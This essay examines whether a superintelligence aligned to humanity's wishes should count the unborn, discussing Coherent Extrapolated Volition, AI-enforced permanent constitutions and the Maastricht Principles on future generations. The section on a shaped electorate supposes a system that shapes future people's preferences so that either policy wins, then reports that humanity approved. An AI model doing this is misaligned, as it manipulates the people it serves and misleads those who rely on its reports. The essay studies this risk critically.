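The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B would follow his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, rather than his decision. The system would estimate everyone's volition and act where the results largely agree.

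Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity could outweigh a confused preference of 60%. He also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity toward a particular future.

The system starts from the wishes of "those billions now in existence". Yudkowsky expected that trillions of people or more might live later, and acknowledged that their lives might seem to matter far more than those of the living. He still thought some key decisions rightly belong to the living, because later minds will grow out of theirs, but he wanted these decisions to be "not beyond the rethinking of future generations". The system would give the unborn some protection by looking ahead for harm to any part of the future that people will come to value. The living could also admit new members. In Yudkowsky's example, a majority extends citizenship to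 chimpanzees, and a majority could presumably do the same for people not yet born.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the starting group should include people born in the future, along with the dead, embryos, animals and digital minds. One option was to begin with living adults and let their extrapolated wishes decide whom to add. He conceded that this might favor the original group's interests over those of outsiders.

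A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, defends starting with existing humans instead of including mammals or the dead. It argues that if those left out deserve a say, the living will realise this on reflection and give them one. It adds that those left out cannot protest or withdraw their support, and that "people who are still alive" is a simple boundary that rival groups could accept without fighting over the system.

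These are mostly reasons for avoiding a conflict among the living, and they don't show that the boundary is fair. One reason the same account gives for including young children and uncontacted tribes, who have no power over the project either, is that "they'll actually be present in the future", which is also true of a child born next year. Around 360,000 babies are born each day, and if the system fixed its list of people at midnight, a girl born at 11 p.m. would help to choose humanity's future, but one born two hours later would not. Arbital does not explain why the unborn should be treated differently from the first girl. The unborn come up as a group only in a comment by a reader, who imagines a woman with many children demanding weight for future generations.

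Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, objects that if a system follows the wishes of one group, anyone outside that group counts only as far as its members care about them. Moret imagines a system that follows the wishes of men alone. On reflection, men might decide to treat women's interests as equal to their own, but it would still be wrong to make women depend on this. Moret makes this argument on behalf of animals and digital minds. It is less pressing for the unborn because, as Moret accepts, people care more about other humans than about farm animals. But Moret also observes that people favour those close to them, including in time. A grandchild can therefore expect more from the living than someone born 300 years from now.

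The British computer scientist Stuart Russell has defended having machines consider animals only as far as humans care about them. According to Moret, he argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that human preferences already include the well-being of animals, and that it may be hard to justify building a machine that cares about animals more than humans do. Someone could extend this argument to the unborn and ask why a machine should protect them if the living would not. One reply is that people often want rules that are stricter than their everyday choices. For example, a parliament may pass a law on nuclear waste because it expects ministers to be tempted by cheap containers. Russell also discussed Parfit's puzzles about how many people there should be in the book, but he did not claim to have solved them.

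How badly the unborn fare also depends on whether the living choose once or repeatedly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that developers may have to ask affected populations for their preferences periodically, for instance through votes, because laws and attitudes change. If a superintelligence did this, someone born in 2090 would be left out only until she was old enough to take part, as in any democracy. She could then vote to reverse most of what earlier people had chosen, but not choices whose effects were permanent.

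### Predicting what the unborn would want

Researchers have already trained AI models to speak for absent people. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), they adapted language models to represent particular individuals in a group trying to reach a consensus. The individuals existed, so the researchers could compare each model with the person it represented. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) observes that researchers mostly judge AI representatives this way, as delegates, by how accurately they reproduce the preferences people have expressed in surveys. It proposes also studying trustees, which would act in people's best interests even when those differ from what people currently want.

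No survey can show what a resident of Mumbai in 2180 will prefer, so an AI model of her could only act as a trustee, and she could no more correct it than she could a human proxy. Extrapolated volition does not avoid the problem, because it starts from a person's current self, which Yudkowsky compared to the foothills of a mountain, and someone who has not been born has no current self.

A superintelligence could predict some preferences of people not yet born with confidence. Almost everyone in 2180 will want clean water, for example. But the system can treat clean water as an interest without giving anyone a vote. A vote would add something only on questions that divide people, such as religion or how to share wealth, and those preferences are the hardest to predict 150 years ahead.

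Suppose that the system could predict them all and gave each person one vote. The 10 billion people born by 2100 would have about 55% of the votes:

10 ÷ (10 + 8.2) ≈ 0.55

The count stops at 2100 only because the population estimate does. If about 130 million people were born every year for the next 10,000 years, there would be 1.3 trillion future people, and the living would have about 0.6% of the votes. The unborn could then require the living to give up nearly everything for later people. Neither legal definition of future generations has an end date that would prevent this. Giving later votes less weight would count as discrimination under the *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations*.

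Votes would also do little for the people who most need protection. If the count stopped at 2100, people living above the waste site in 300 years would have no vote. If it continued for 10,000 years, everyone who benefited from cheap waste disposal would outnumber the few thousand people living above the site.

A five-year-old cannot vote, but she has a right to life that no majority may override. Similarly, if the unborn have rights against the living, a superintelligence would have to refuse any choice that violated those rights, but it would not have to give the unborn a vote. Someone who believes they have such rights may therefore prefer to limit what the living can choose rather than extend the vote.

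### An electorate that the system has shaped

A superintelligence would affect where people live and whom they meet, and so which people are born, as in the non-identity problem. It would probably also affect what those people want, through their education and surroundings. The outcome of a vote that included the unborn would then depend partly on what the system did.

Suppose humanity has to decide whether to stay on Earth or settle other planets. Of the 8.2 billion people alive, 60% want to leave and 40% want to stay. Suppose also that 90% of the 10 billion people born later will favour whichever way of life they grow up with.

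| If the system prepares people to | Living supporters | Later supporters | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on Earth | 3.28 billion | 9 billion | 67% |
| Settle other planets | 4.92 billion | 9 billion | 76% |

Each policy wins a large majority among the people who would exist if the system adopted it, so the system could choose either one and correctly report that humanity approved. Yudkowsky noticed a similar circularity in his own proposal. The system he proposed predicts what people will value, but its own actions are among the main things that determine the future, and he had not yet worked out how to prevent an endless loop.

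One possible solution is to ask what later people would want if the system did nothing. Arbital rejects a version of this, because people without the system's help might have damaged their own minds by then. Most of the people in that imagined world will also never exist, so it is unclear why their wishes should count.

A superintelligence that had to satisfy as many preferences as possible would have a reason to bring about people who are easily satisfied, such as people who never want to travel or to change the rules. Parents and schools have always influenced what the next generation wants, and nobody thinks this makes its votes worthless, but they are not also in charge of counting those votes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that if developers define success as satisfying expressed preferences, they cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that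 changes what people want. That argument concerns living people, but it applies with more force to the unborn, because they have no earlier preferences to compare with the new ones.

A safer method would be to count only the preferences that people would have under every policy the system might adopt. In the example, this removes later people's views on settling other planets but keeps their wish for clean water and freedom from violence. The system could use the resulting short list of basic interests to limit what the living choose, without having to treat the unborn as voters.

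### A vote to have no descendants

Suppose all 8.2 billion people freely agree to have no more children and ask a superintelligence to help them live comfortably until the last of them dies. If it defers only to the living, it should comply. The resulting extinction would be a tragedy but would violate nobody's rights, as Feinberg argued about a religion that forbade sex.

If a superintelligence counts the votes of the unborn, a vote on a proposal to prevent all further births has two consistent results. If the system expects later people to exist, it counts their votes, they defeat the proposal, and they are born. If it expects nobody else to exist, it has no further votes to count, the proposal passes, and nobody else is born. Counting votes therefore gives the system no way to choose between the two results. The definition of future generations in the Maastricht Principles doesn't help,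 because it covers only people who will exist, and who will exist depends on the vote.

Limits that protect later people's options also seem to permit the vote, because there would be no later people. They would forbid it only if they included a duty to keep humanity going. Basson and colleagues quote a possible source for such a duty, Article 3 of UNESCO's 1997 declaration, in which states agreed that present generations should strive to ensure "the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind". This is an objective duty but a soft one, and a duty to strive hardly obliges any particular person to have a child.

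A unanimous vote to end humanity is very unlikely. If 70% of people voted for it and 30% wanted children, the system could carry out the decision only by preventing the 30% from having them. This would violate the right to found a family, which living people already have under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A system following Yudkowsky's version of deference would probably also refuse, because under that version a minority with strong wishes can block a drastic change. In any realistic version of this case, the rights of the living protect humanity's future better than any rights the unborn might hold.

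### A constitution for 10,000 years

Suppose that the living adopt a constitution and tell the system to enforce it, without amendment, for 10,000 years, or about 400 generations. Even a good constitution would fit badly after a few of them. Yudkowsky asked how Americans in 1800 would have judged the country in 2000. The end of slavery would have horrified many, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If they could have made their values permanent, they would have prevented changes that nearly everyone now considers progress.

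Past generations have lacked the means to bind later ones permanently, because later people could amend a constitution, ignore it or overthrow the government. A superintelligence could remove these possibilities. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a regime can never be sure its human supporters will stay loyal, but could guarantee the loyalty of AI supporters much more easily. A global government with no rivals might then keep its constitution for an extremely long time. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same danger over a shorter period. If people build their 2026 values into the systems that govern them, those systems may be working against what people value in 2050.

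The objection to binding later generations long predates AI. In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that the living may use it and the dead have no power over it. He calculated from French mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire by then, because enforcing them longer would rely on force instead of right.

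Jefferson anticipated the objection that later generations can repeal laws they dislike, and answered that factions and corrupt representatives make repeal difficult. Madison replied in February 1790 that earlier generations leave improvements as well as burdens, so they may fairly pass on some of the debts that paid for the improvements. He also feared that property would become insecure if every law lapsed at once, and suggested that people who leave a law in place tacitly consent to it.

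Madison had the stronger argument for ordinary laws. A rule against engineering deadly viruses should not lapse just because the people who made it have died. But people tacitly consent to a law only if they could have repealed it, and under the 10,000-year constitution they could not. The two men's arguments therefore lead to the same conclusion in this case.

France's revolutionaries adopted a similar principle in 1793. Article 28 of their declaration of rights provides that a people always has the right to review, reform and change its constitution, and that one generation cannot subject future generations to its laws. The constitution that contained the declaration never took effect, but the article's wording is still useful because it gives the right to a continuing people and limits each generation's power, whether or not the unborn can hold rights.

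Principle 5(b) of the *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* goes further by including self-determination among the rights of future generations. In their comment on it, Basson and colleagues cite the treaties that contain this right but do not discuss whether one generation's laws could violate it. The two main human rights covenants give the right to "all peoples", so the right is easier to apply to a continuing people than to a generation. On that reading, a constitution that the Māori could not change for 10,000 years would violate a right that the Māori already have.

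Treating the dead as an outside power goes a step further, since people usually invoke self-determination against a colonial ruler or another state. Jefferson made this comparison when he wrote that one generation is to another as one independent nation is to another. For most laws the comparison is exaggerated, because people can amend their grandparents' laws but not a neighbouring country's. It becomes accurate if a machine enforces the grandparents' laws and nobody can change its instructions. No court has interpreted self-determination this way, but it is a reasonable extension of Principle 5(b).

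Letting only the living choose would not reliably prevent such a constitution. Yudkowsky thought that humanity's extrapolated volition might well adopt a permanent bill of rights, binding even if people later changed their minds. He refused to write one into the system because he expected to get at least three of every ten rights wrong. Under his approach programmers don't fix the rights in advance, but the first generation to use the system could still bind all later ones.

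### Limits that keep later choices open

A short rule could limit what living people may do with the system. It could require that the people alive at any time remain able to change the system's instructions or replace it, and that nobody use it to cause irreversible damage to what later people will need. People in 2090 could then repeal an unwise law, and the system would refuse to bury waste in containers that will leak and poison a valley.

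Yudkowsky included part of this in his proposal. He wanted the system to leave options open and wait for people to decide where humanity's future course is unpredictable. He also thought that a system should not begin with steps that nobody can undo. However, he presented these as good design rather than as a duty to anyone, so the living could still choose to abandon them.

No system can keep every option open. Later people can inherit a wetland or a city built on it, but not both. Some irreversible choices are clearly worth making. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, and a superintelligence might be able to end it by wiping out the few kinds of mosquito that spread it. Later people could not undo this, but they would lose very little that they could have used, and many of their ancestors would survive. The limit should therefore depend on how much a loss would restrict later people,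 which requires judgment. Brown Weiss's principle of conserving options has the same difficulty.

A libertarian might object that a ban on permanent constitutions is itself a permanent constitution. It is, but it leaves later people more freedom than any rule it prevents, because it only stops each generation from taking that freedom away from the next. The case is harder when binding later people would protect them, as an unamendable ban on slavery would. Under the short limit, a majority in 2400 could repeal that ban. A few rights could be entrenched against everyone, but then Yudkowsky's worry about getting them wrong would apply. Making such rights very difficult to repeal, for example by requiring large majorities in several votes over 50 years, would probably be safer than making repeal impossible.

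If developers write the limits, a few people will decide what everyone else may choose, but if the living vote on the limits, they may vote for weak ones. Some researchers would nevertheless fix certain standards regardless of people's preferences. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, argues against aligning AI with the sum of human preferences, because even coherent and legitimate preferences often lead societies toward collapse. It instead proposes a fixed minimum of competence within the bounds of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. People's differing values could shape the system's behaviour only above that minimum.

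The preferences that proposal excludes are those of living people, and it was not designed to protect the unborn. But its requirement of lawfulness could protect them indirectly. If a treaty required states to keep groundwater safe for future generations, a lawful system would refuse to help a government breach it. The protection would last only as long as the treaty, which the living could amend or leave.

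### What the legal texts require of AI

Principle 17(m) of the *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* makes it a violation for a state to develop or use AI systems "that threaten the full enjoyment of human rights of future generations". Principle 17(l) covers surveillance and other "means of social control" that would infringe those rights, and Principle 17(p) covers harmful reproductive technologies. Together they would restrict a state that wanted to use a superintelligence to breed or train a compliant population. The Principles do not discuss that case, but a superintelligence would need such means to choose which future people it defers to.

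Basson and colleagues mainly discuss familiar risks in their comment on Principle 17(m), such as algorithmic discrimination, unemployment and disinformation. They also warn that some forms of AI development may seriously threaten "human existence". That warning is hard to reconcile with their definition of future generations, under which human extinction violates no future person's rights. Principle 17(m) works better against a system that keeps humanity alive but permanently subject to rules that people cannot change.

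Basson and colleagues find little support in binding law for a specific duty about AI and the unborn. They argue that the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI and human rights, which does not explicitly mention the rights of future generations, protects them by implication, because states must manage risks throughout an AI system's life and many systems will operate far into the future. This is plausible for a system that runs for 30 years, but it is harder to believe that the governments that negotiated the treaty were agreeing to protect people from a 10,000-year constitution. The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI came closer to the issue in 2024, when it warned against passing the risks of AI on to future generations, as has happened with climate change, but its report does not bind states.

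The United Nations' Declaration on Future Generations includes a commitment by governments to use new technologies for everyone's benefit and to reduce the risks through "effective, inclusive and equitable governance at all levels". This commitment mentions neither AI nor future generations. Most of it concerns inequality between rich and poor countries, including access to digital technology and the transfer of know-how. A government could cite the word "inclusive" to argue that future people must have a say in how a superintelligence works, but the emphasis on today's inequalities suggests that the commitment was meant for people and countries that exist now.

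All these texts are addressed to states or other human institutions. If a company built a superintelligence that would obey only the people alive in 2030, however long it ran, the legal complaint would be against the company and the government that allowed it. Principle 19(f) also requires states to regulate research that poses a foreseeable and substantial risk to future generations. States would have to fulfill that duty, and the company its own duty under Principle 25 to assess and disclose risks, before anyone switched the system on. Once the system was enforcing one generation's wishes against all the others, courts might be unable to order it to stop.
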